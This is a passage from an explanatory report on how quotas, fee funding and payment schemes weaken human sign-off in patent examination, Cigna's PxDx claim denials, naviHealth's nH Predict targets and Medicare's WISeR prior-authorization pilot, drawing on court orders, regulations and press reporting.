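Once Wilson-deGrazia and his co-authors accounted for these amendments, immediate grants no longer rose with experience, and rose with grade only at GS-14. They found no significant difference in examination quality between an immediate grant with an amendment and a grant after one formal rejection, and the amendment cut the remaining waiting time by more than half. They warn that giving examiners more time per case might weaken the incentive to use these amendments.

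This is a good explanation for many immediate grants. But the 9 to 19 points cover all grants, however many rounds they took, and the objection does not explain why European approval of drug patents drops after a promotion. The critics also do not explain a rise at GS-14. They recommend studying the signing programme, and the supervision evidence supports that recommendation.

In *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination*, Matcham takes a more favourable view of the office as a whole. His model implies that its screening is relatively effective, largely because examiners are well motivated. That is compatible with the evidence on time, because a conscientious examiner can still run out of hours. In 2010, a junior examiner told consultants that the job felt like "essentially fighting for my life".

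### What the office earns from a grant

The patent office has a financial interest in granting patents, though the examiner's quota would matter even without it. Since 1991 the office has been funded almost entirely by fees, most of which it collects only if it grants the patent. In fiscal year 2011, examining an application cost about $3,600, but a large company paid only $1,090 for it, so a refusal left the office about $2,500 short. A grant brought in another $1,510 at once and up to $7,570 in renewal fees over roughly the next twelve years. Small firms and individuals paid half as much.

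Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, compared the office's grants before and after the 1991 change to see whether it affected decisions. Grants shifted towards the applications that bring in the most money, which are those from large companies and those in technologies where owners usually renew their patents. The shift was stronger when the office showed signs of being short of funds. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that its managers were trying to keep the office running, not to enlarge their budget for its own sake.

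The pattern of grants suggests that the patent office somehow steered examiners towards granting more, but it is less clear how a budget shortfall influences their decisions. Examiners work with considerable autonomy, and Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that other scholars doubted the office could steer them this way.

Repeat filings give the office another incentive to grant patents. A refused applicant can reopen the case for a further fee, so the office can't permanently clear an application by refusing it. The Hamilton Project reports that as the backlog grows, the office grants relatively more patents in the technologies where applicants most often file again.

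### Proposed reforms and their cost

Frakes and Wasserman would raise examination fees to cover the cost of examination and abolish the fee for issuing a patent. They would keep renewal fees, because an owner who stops paying releases the invention to the public, but they would put the money in a separate fund for rebates to small applicants. Wasserman told the United States Senate that covering the office's costs should remove its incentive to grant patents, and that abolishing the issuance fee would be a further safeguard if that incentive remained. They would also limit repeat filings to one.

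Frakes and Wasserman suggest cutting the hours per case by less than 10 to 15% at each promotion, or phasing in the cut over a year so that examiners can adjust. The quota's deadline matters as well as its size. According to *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024), deadlines encourage procrastination, but continuous targets may take away flexibility that helps quality.

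Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time for secondary drug patents would cost about $20 million a year and save about $32 million in litigation. The litigation savings could plausibly be anywhere from $4 million to $47 million, so they alone might not cover the cost. Patients could gain far more from cheaper generic drugs, about $3.9 billion, but lower profits might also discourage companies from developing new medicines.

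The pair estimated that doubling examination time across all fields would cost $660 million a year and save $904 million. *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'*, on the patent news site IPWatchdog, attributes $603 million of the savings to less litigation and fewer formal challenges. That is less than the cost, so the proposal pays for itself only if the other $301 million, from shorter correspondence with applicants, is included. The site's founder, the patent attorney Gene Quinn, doubts that doubling the time would let examiners find the evidence that turns up in a million-dollar court challenge. He does not object to giving examiners more time, but thinks that talk of "bad patents" ignores how much inventors depend on protection.

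### A quota on the examiner and a stake for the employer

Patent examiners gain nothing from applicants' fees, but they have a quota to meet. The quota does the most harm where a proper refusal takes the most work, as with secondary drug patents. Fee income gives the office as a whole a separate incentive, which favours the applicants who pay the most.

Time pressure and dependence on fees are separate problems, so fixing one would leave the other in place. Even if examination fees covered every cost, a GS-14 examiner would still have half the hours of a GS-7 and would have to grant when they ran out. Doubling examiners' time would not stop an underfunded office from losing money on each refusal. The two problems can also reinforce each other, because longer reviews cost the office more and lead to more refusals, which bring in no issuance or renewal fees.

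Public ownership removes neither problem. The Patent Office has no shareholders, and its examiners are civil servants. The loan officer with ten minutes per file would be no better off at a public lender that gave her the same amount of time and relied on fees from completed loans.

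## Insurance company doctors who confirm algorithmic denials

For doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, the quick option has been to sign a denial, whereas a patent examiner who runs out of time grants the patent. A denial also saves money for whoever funds the patient's plan. According to press reports, employees at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, risked discipline if patients stayed in care longer than software had predicted. Patients have sued over both practices, but as of August 2026, neither court had decided whether the insurer broke the law.

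### The medical director's job

In utilization review, an insurer decides whether care is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. Review before treatment is called prior authorization. Insurers also review care while it continues, such as during a nursing home stay, and after it ends, when the bill arrives.

In many states, a company doctor, usually called a medical director, must review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Regulators told the news organisation ProPublica, which investigated Cigna's system in 2023, that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's coverage policies and use their own expertise.

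When software recommends a denial, the medical director reviews the recommendation and approves it by signing the denial. The director is supposed to catch denials that the patient's condition does not justify. Like the loan officer, medical directors are not structurally independent of the company they work for, in this case the insurer.

Who profits from a denial depends on who funds the plan. If an employer buys insurance for its staff, the insurer keeps whatever it does not pay out. Many large employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to process the claims. The employer then saves money immediately, while the insurer benefits less directly, because it can show its clients lower costs. The patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Cigna alleges that Cigna both funded and administered the plans of five of the six people suing, which Cigna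 denies. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount to cover each older or disabled member, so every day of care an insurer does not cover adds to its margin.

### PxDx at Cigna

Cigna's ordinary way of denying a claim was slow. Staff entered the claim, a nurse screened it and a medical director reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that this could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay many small bills without looking at them. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010 to find savings, built a cheaper process with his team. Cigna called it PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". According to ProPublica's account, which draws on internal documents and interviews with former employees, it works like this:

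1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one acceptable.
2. A claim arrives with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis, and the software compares them with the list.
3. If the codes match, Cigna can pay automatically.
4. If they don't match, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.
5. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically, without opening the patients' files.
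6. The patient gets a letter, signed by the medical director, saying that the care was not medically necessary.

Cigna sent one of these letters to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, denying coverage for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected, and after an outside reviewer eventually examined the case, Cigna's denial looked hard to defend.

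Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, 300,000 denials take 100 hours in total. Three medical directors handled at least 264,000 cases between them. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took about ten seconds.

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The scorecard was close to a throughput quota, though ProPublica describes no required number and no punishment for a doctor who stopped to open a file. A doctor would still have had little reason to open one. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims in the queue lacked even basic patient information, such as race and gender.

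An internal Cigna presentation shows why the review had to be so quick. In 2014, Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Before adding the test to its PxDx list, the company estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If an ordinary review cost a few hundred dollars per denial, it would have cost more than it saved, so the denials were worth making only if nobody reviewed them properly.

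### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. In a later statement, included in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said PxDx does not keep anyone from getting care, because the review happens after treatment, and that most patients owe nothing extra even when it denies a claim. It also said PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and resembles checks that the federal Medicare agency has used for years.

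Comparing two codes with a list is much simpler than what most people mean by AI, although it is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a fixed procedure. Paying matching claims quickly does benefit doctors and patients. But neither point explains what the medical director contributes when the codes don't match. ProPublica also reports that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds, which weakens the comparison with Medicare. Cigna (2025) admits in its formal answer to the lawsuit that it has used PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

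### What the judge allowed to proceed

The lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's report. Cigna asked the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California to dismiss it. A judge deciding such a request generally assumes that the allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March, therefore does not establish how PxDx worked or how long the doctors spent on each case.

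Judge Dale Drozd let two claims go forward. The first is that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, by ignoring plan terms that reserve decisions on medical necessity for a medical director. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. Even under the standard most favourable to Cigna, Drozd held that the plan's wording does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

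The second claim relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets people sue over business practices that violate other laws. Here the other law is section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed and competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

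The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also removed three of the six patients from the two surviving claims, finding that PxDx had never processed their bills. Cigna had said so in a sworn statement, and the patients offered no evidence against it. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is still named. A fourth patient, Randall Rentsch, had sued too late to use the California law.

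By 24 August 2026, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as plaintiffs, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the patients ask to represent a wider class by 29 October and that Cigna reply in January 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

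### nH Predict at naviHealth

UnitedHealth's case concerns post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. This description comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Wendell Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices.

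The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family paid for nearly a year more, until he died. The lawsuit alleges that the algorithm determined when his coverage would end.

Potter also summarises reporting by the health news site STAT on naviHealth's internal documents. In 2023, the company reportedly set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. No court has ruled on whether these reports are accurate.

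A 1% target would leave very little room for judgment. On a predicted stay of 20 days, it would allow a deviation of about five hours. If naviHealth applied the target to an employee's average across ten such patients, the employee could give one patient two extra days, but the other nine stays would then have to average no more than 20 days. The target would also make the software hard to test, because when staff end a stay on the predicted day, the prediction looks correct in the records whether or not the patient was ready to leave.

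UnitedHealth answers that the lawsuit rests on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March records this answer but leaves the question for later in the case. Even if the company is right about the software's formal role, the reported target would still matter, because a prediction can influence coverage decisions when the people making them can get into trouble for departing from it.

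The order also cites an October 2024 United States Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the patients' account but is weak evidence about the software, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. The court also accepted, for the purposes of this order, UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. Both provide post-acute care, so nH Predict may not account for all of the increase.

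### Where the UnitedHealth case stands

Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the patients' claims because federal law overrides much state regulation of Medicare Advantage. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that comes with a contract. They depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

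The March order requires UnitedHealth to give the patients' lawyers records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. It must also produce documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and on whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. It does not have to produce the source code or underlying data. The personnel records should show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it.

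In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadlines for gathering evidence and for seeking class certification. UnitedHealth then tried to add a defence based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, the patients' lawyers objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier.

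### Too little time to disagree, or a penalty for disagreeing

If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's check failed at the first of the four steps. The doctors did not examine the cases, so their skill and honesty made no difference. At naviHealth, an employee could reportedly have examined the patient's situation and noticed that the predicted date was too early, but the threat of discipline would have discouraged them from reporting it and perhaps, after a few warnings, from looking closely.

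The two failures need different remedies. Cigna's doctors signed fifty denials in ten seconds, and at that pace they would catch few errors even if they were protected from dismissal. An extra hour per patient would not help naviHealth's staff much if they still had to meet the target.

Longer reviews would also be expensive. If Cigna's doctors had spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy about 145 doctors full time for those two months. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he called inefficient. He also argued that everyone benefits when insurers refuse to pay for unnecessary care. That is true when the care is unnecessary, but a mismatch between two codes doesn't settle whether it was. If its doctors had to properly review each denial, Cigna might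 well go back to paying many of these small claims.

If a doctor can confirm a denial in a second but must open a file to overturn one, a scorecard that counts closed cases also rewards denials.

### State laws that require a human decision

California's section 1367.01(e) was law long before the lawsuit. It restricts who may deny care, which mainly helps wrong denials get noticed, because a competent doctor is more likely than a clerk to spot them. It does not specify what the doctor must do. Drozd's ruling suggests that a signature alone is not enough, at least if the allegations are true.

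Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI, algorithms and "other software tools" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make the decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The wording is broad enough that Cigna's argument about whether PxDx is an algorithm would probably not matter, and the law covers reviews after treatment as well as before it. Insurers must also review the software's performance periodically, but the law does not require them to check the doctors' decisions afterward.

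Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who signs denials in batches would struggle to claim compliance, but one who opens each file for twenty seconds might be able to.

State laws of this kind do not bind employers that fund their own health plans, and federal law largely overrides them in Medicare Advantage. Drozd found that ERISA does not override section 1367.01(e) where it regulates insurance, because the section changes what insurers and customers may agree to. For example, Californians can no longer accept automated denials in return for a lower premium.

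In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services told Medicare Advantage insurers that software may help predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending coverage. This guidance would not stop an insurer from giving its staff a target for following the predictions. An employee who wants to meet the target can usually find another reason in the patient's file to end coverage on the predicted date.

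### Federal limits on pay and dismissal

Two federal rules forbid basing decisions about a reviewer's hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on "the likelihood that the individual will support the denial of benefits". 29 CFR 2590.715-2719 covers most employer health plans, including self-funded ones, and 29 CFR 2560.503-1(b)(7) covers employers' disability benefits. When regulators issued the health rule in 2010, they explained that a plan could not base bonuses on the number of denials or choose a medical expert because of the expert's reputation for certain outcomes.

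These rules mainly protect reporting, though they also limit how reviewers are hired. They would help a medical director who lost a bonus for overturning too many denials. They don't cover workload, so a plan can apparently pay reviewers by the number of cases they close, even where closing a case quickly means denying it.

The health rule applies to employer plans such as those in the Cigna case, where the reported problem was how little time doctors spent on each case. It does not apply to Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth's staff reportedly faced discipline, or to the contractors in Medicare's WISeR pilot, whose pay depends partly on the spending they prevent. Even if it did apply, UnitedHealth could argue that a target for keeping stays close to the predicted length rewards accuracy rather than denials, since a stay that is too short also misses the target.

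| Rule | Step it mainly protects | Minimum time per case | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1367.01(e) | Noticed | None | State regulator; patients, through the unfair competition law |
| California, Senate Bill 1120 | Examined | None | State regulator, which may also inspect the software |
| Arizona, House Bill 2175 | Examined | None | State insurance regulator |
| Federal rules on reviewers' hiring, pay and dismissal | Reported | None | Labor Department; patients and disability claimants, in court |

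None of the rules in the table directly protects the last step, acting on the report. A medical director who refuses to sign blocks the denial for the moment, because the insurer needs a doctor's decision, but these rules do not stop the insurer from passing the file to a colleague.

California's law sets maximum times for reviews, to stop insurers from keeping patients waiting, but no minimum. A minimum would be easy to check, and it would rule out 1.2-second reviews, though a doctor could evade it by leaving a file open while doing something else. Regulators could also look for rushed reviews without a fixed minimum by asking for the time stamps on each doctor's decisions, the kind of evidence that Laux and Ruschemeier suggest for automation bias.

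Patients are badly placed to enforce any of this. If an employer health plan breaks the federal rule, a patient can generally skip the rest of the internal appeal and go to court, where the judge does not have to defer to the plan's decision. But the denial letter does not show how long the doctor spent on the case or how the doctor's bonus works. Van Terheyden learned about PxDx from reporters. In the UnitedHealth case, the patients' lawyers needed more than two years and a court order to get records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators.

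## Medicare's WISeR pilot: human sign-off by contractors paid for denials

The main incentive in Medicare's WISeR pilot is public. The federal government pays private technology companies a share of the money they save by refusing treatment, and nothing for the requests they grant. A clinician must confirm every refusal, but that clinician works for the company that earns the fee.

### How a request becomes a refusal

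WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a six-year test of prior authorization in Original Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly instead of going through a Medicare Advantage insurer. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced the test in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). Original Medicare had required prior authorization for only a short list of services. On 1 January 2026, CMS extended the requirement to 13 more services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds, in six states. CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet* lists one company for each state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

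According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a request goes through these steps:

1. The doctor's office sends the request and the patient's records to the company.
2. The company uses its software and clinical staff to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules. It should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
3. If the request meets the rules, the company grants it, and the permission lasts 120 days.
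4. If the company intends to refuse, a clinician must first review the request and confirm that it falls short.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.
6. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and send the bill. Medicare then denies the claim, and the ordinary appeals process begins.

Doctors may skip prior authorization altogether, but Medicare then holds the claim until the company has reviewed the records.

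The clinician in step 4 has much the same job as Cigna's medical directors. CMS requires the clinician's confirmation only for refusals, so this step protects patients from wrongful refusals but not Medicare from paying for unnecessary care.

### What the company earns

For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the company an amount with four components:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

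- The regional benchmark is what Medicare paid on average, over the previous 12 months in that state, for a visit that included the service. CMS adjusts it to current local prices and leaves out the patient's share of the bill.
- The discount is the share of claims for that service in that state that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It stops the company from collecting a fee for savings that Medicare would have made without it.
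- The payment rate is 25% for every service in every state. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had earlier put the companies' share at up to 20%. The guide's figure reflects an amendment to their agreements with CMS.
- The quality multiplier depends on how many of the available quality points the company earns in a quarter. It is 100% for a company with at least 85% of the points, 95% for one with 60 to 84%, and 90% for one with less.

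The quality multiplier applies to all of a company's payments for the quarter, including those for denying claims after treatment.

Suppose the benchmark for a service is $1,000 and the discount is 10%. A company with a top quality score then earns $225 ($1,000 × 0.90 × 0.25) for a denial that stands. The table also includes a hypothetical cost of $50 per review.

| What the company does | Payment | Cost of reviews | Result |
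|---|---|---|---|
| Grants the request | $0 | $50 | −$50 |
| Refuses, and the refusal stands (top quality score) | $225 | $50 | +$175 |
| Refuses, and the refusal stands (lowest quality score) | $202.50 | $50 | +$152.50 |
| Refuses, then grants the request on resubmission | $0 | $100 | −$100 |

The company makes more money by refusing a borderline request if the refusal has more than an 18% chance of standing. With the lowest quality score, the threshold is 20%. The cost of a second review affects the threshold much more. If that review includes a call between doctors and costs $150, the threshold is 40%.

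The formula sets only the company's income, so a clinician on a fixed salary would gain nothing directly from a refusal. But CMS's payment rules don't limit how a company pays its clinicians or how many cases it gives them, and the company has a reason to prefer clinicians who confirm refusals.

### The safeguards and their limits

CMS argues that the design discourages wrongful refusals, and its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections besides the clinician's review. The company gets no fee for a refusal that it reverses on resubmission or that is overturned on appeal, and CMS takes back any fee it has already paid. Doctors can resubmit a request any number of times, and the company bears the cost of each review but can earn only one fee in total. CMS also audits the companies' decisions and can demand a corrective-action plan, withhold payment or remove a company from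 the pilot.

Together, these are serious protections. If doctors routinely contest bad refusals, a company that refuses carelessly will pay for many extra reviews and earn little from them. Removal from the pilot could cost a company years of income, a much larger threat than a lower quality score.

The financial safeguards work only when somebody contests the refusal. A doctor can appeal only after performing the treatment and billing for it. A patient who goes without the treatment has no claim to appeal, so the company keeps its fee. The guide also lets companies refuse requests because of technical errors or insufficient paperwork, and its conditions for payment do not exclude such refusals. If a clinic never sends a missing form, the company can earn the same $225 as it would for stopping a useless operation. A request made more than 120 days after the first decision counts as new, so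 refusing the same patient again can earn another fee.

In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), EFF published about 1,000 pages of documents it obtained by suing CMS, including the guide to the quality scores. EFF points out that a low score reduces a contractor's payments by only 5 to 10%.

Because the cut applies to every payment in the quarter, it can still cost a company more than it earned from wrongful refusals. But a company in the lowest band could make up the loss with about 11% more refusals that stand, and a company whose score falls from 100% to 85% of the points loses nothing. The score also combines accuracy with other measures, such as speed. In Gujarat, the least accurate auditors earned a third less than the most accurate, and an auditor's fee did not depend on whether the plant passed.

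CMS would also have to find the errors before it could punish them, and it has its own interest in refusals. In the example, Medicare avoids a $1,000 bill and pays the company $225, so the agency that checks the companies saves money when their refusals stand. It also has to answer to patients and Congress when those refusals are wrong.

### The first months

CMS intervened early, writing to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. EFF obtained the letters, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) published them that October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, as part of a release of more than 800 pages.

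Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* describes the complaints in the letters. Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on 6 February, some for as long as 23 days. CMS wrote on 27 February that Zyter had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer missed the January opening date for its online portal and then an extended deadline in February, so CMS demanded a corrective-action plan and threatened to withhold payment.

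The letter to Virtix, dated 17 March, bears most directly on the incentive to refuse. In it, CMS cited empty or unfinished decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" about Virtix's compliance with the pilot's guidance. According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it granted in the first three months, and CMS required a corrective-action plan from Virtix too. Virtix and one other company together refused more than 20,000 requests in that period.

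Genzeon took "full responsibility" for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Virtix acknowledged procedural problems, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

Long delays were common. One request went unanswered for 83 days, according to a status report that EFF obtained. The University of Washington's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days for answers, and almost 100 of their patients were waiting for steroid injections in April. A survey of 16 hospitals in the state found that procedures that had taken about two weeks to arrange now took four to eight weeks. The Washington figures come from *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the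 pilot, but CMS records also show widespread delays.

The senator's report includes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman with severe back pain. Virtix refused his injection on 4 March. He got approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request, and by then he had been unable to drive or leave the house. The formula would pay Virtix nothing for this case because the refusal did not stand, which protects Medicare from paying a fee for a mistake but did not shorten Edgerly's wait.

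Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours to get his injections. He had to make the trip twice for one treatment because nobody had told him about the new requirement. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill out a form, Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

A rushed launch explains the delays better than the fee, which probably does not account for most of them. A company earns nothing from a request it has not answered, and slow answers lower its quality score. CMS started the pilot only six months after announcing it. About a month before the start, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. The company planned to grant every request until the software worked, although it would earn nothing for those approvals. It still had features to finish in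 April.

### What the approval figures show

In Texas, Cohere Health granted about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, which cites a research service of The Washington Post. More than half of the requests not granted at first were therefore granted later.

If Cohere's doctors granted the extra requests before any refusal went out, they were often overruling the first assessment, and the human check was working despite the fee. If the approvals came only after treating doctors resubmitted their requests, many of the first refusals were mistaken or premature, and the doctors' offices had to correct them. In both cases, refusals that could earn Cohere a fee would make up about 16% of requests. Cohere's chief medical officer, Brian Covino, told Medical Economics that AI should lower denial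 rates when companies use it correctly.

Virtix's record looks worse, but a high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it considered them prone to waste or fraud, so an honest reviewer would also refuse them more often than ordinary care. A high approval rate can be equally uninformative, because a company that approves every request, as Innovaccer planned to do, has not assessed any of them.

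Measuring the companies' accuracy would require independent checks of both denials and approvals. CMS says it audits the companies regularly, but it has published no error rate for any of them. The rate of successful appeals would not be an adequate substitute, because it leaves out every patient who gave up.

In the first study of the pilot, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared how much care patients received in the six pilot states and in other states over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that, relative to the other states, steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it likely that WISeR caused the drop. The data also include patients who are not on Medicare, so the fall among Medicare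 patients may have been larger.

According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without. Besides refusals, the drop includes treatments that doctors never requested, which earn the companies no fee. Some doctors may have stopped proposing treatments they knew were doubtful, while others may have decided that a useful treatment wasn't worth the paperwork.

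Estimates of WISeR's savings will also need to exclude money Medicare would have saved without denying anyone coverage. On the day the pilot began, CMS separately set a flat price for skin substitutes that should cut spending on them by 90%, according to Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

### Paying for the review instead of the refusal

Medicare already had reviewers whose pay did not depend on their decisions. Its regular claims contractors, called Medicare Administrative Contractors, also review some claims and prior authorization requests, and CMS pays them for the cost of reviewing claims. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), contrasts this with how the WISeR companies are paid. The regular contractors still process claims in the six states, but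 for the 13 services they must follow the WISeR company's decision.

Cost-based pay removes the reward for denials, but it also gives a contractor little financial reason to search hard for waste. Fewer than 1% of Medicare claims underwent manual review, according to a 2016 report that GAO cites. CMS can reasonably argue that companies would not invest in better detection without sharing in the savings.

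Medicare had used contingent pay before WISeR. Its Recovery Auditors are paid according to the overpayments they recover, but they review claims only after Medicare has paid them. A wrong finding can cost the hospital money, but the patient has already had the treatment. Under WISeR, companies earn their fees through prior authorization, where a mistake can stop the patient from getting the treatment.

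CMS could keep the companies' software but, instead of paying them for denials, pay a flat fee for each review and a bonus for accuracy, measured by back-checks as in Gujarat. The back-checks would have to cover both approvals and denials so that the bonus didn't simply reward companies for approving requests.

### The GAO finding and the fight in Congress

GAO issued its decision on 12 May 2026, after four Democratic senators asked whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send Congress each new rule before it takes effect. The health department, which includes CMS, argued that the notice announcing WISeR was only guidance and left Medicare's coverage rules unchanged.

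GAO disagreed, finding that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from the regular contractors to the WISeR companies, and that the companies' technology and pay could affect which claims succeed. It therefore concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice as a rule. GAO did not find that anyone had wrongly refused care. It said the eventual effect on coverage decisions was unclear and noted that requiring a licensed clinician was one of CMS's measures to reduce errors.

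The finding allowed opponents to seek a repeal through the Act's special procedure. In July, the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a repeal resolution (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Some Republicans also opposed the pilot. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar programme in Original Medicare.

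That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to wind the pilot down by the end of 2026, according to Health Care Uncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

CMS has considered adding air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans to the pilot in later years, according to a June 2025 planning document among the records that EFF released. A wrongful refusal or a three-week delay could do far more harm with these services than with most of the current ones.

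The pilot was still operating in early December 2026. The stopgap law expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to attach a ban to a spending bill, according to Hanson. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

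## Outside doctors who review denied claims

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for care and rejects the patient's appeal, the patient can often request an external review, though very few denials get this far. A doctor at an independent review organization examines the case, and the insurer must accept the decision. This doctor considers much the same question as the insurer's own medical director but doesn't work for the insurer.

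### How a case reaches an outside doctor

The federal regulation *45 CFR 147.136* (2020) sets minimum standards for state-run external reviews of denied claims. Patients usually have to finish the insurer's internal appeal first, and then have at least four months to request an external review. They can send the reviewer new evidence. The review firm must decide within 45 days, or within 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. If the insurer loses, it must pay without delay, even if it plans to challenge the decision in court.

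External review applies to decisions that involve medical judgment, such as whether a treatment was necessary or experimental. It generally does not apply to disputes about paperwork or about whether the plan covered the patient.

### Who chooses and pays the review firm

In a state system, the insurer pays for the review but cannot choose the reviewer. The state or another independent body assigns a review firm at random or by another impartial method. The Illinois Department of Insurance's *Random Selection of IROs by Director* describes a computerised rotation, and the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 48.43.535* requires the insurance commissioner to keep a rotating list.

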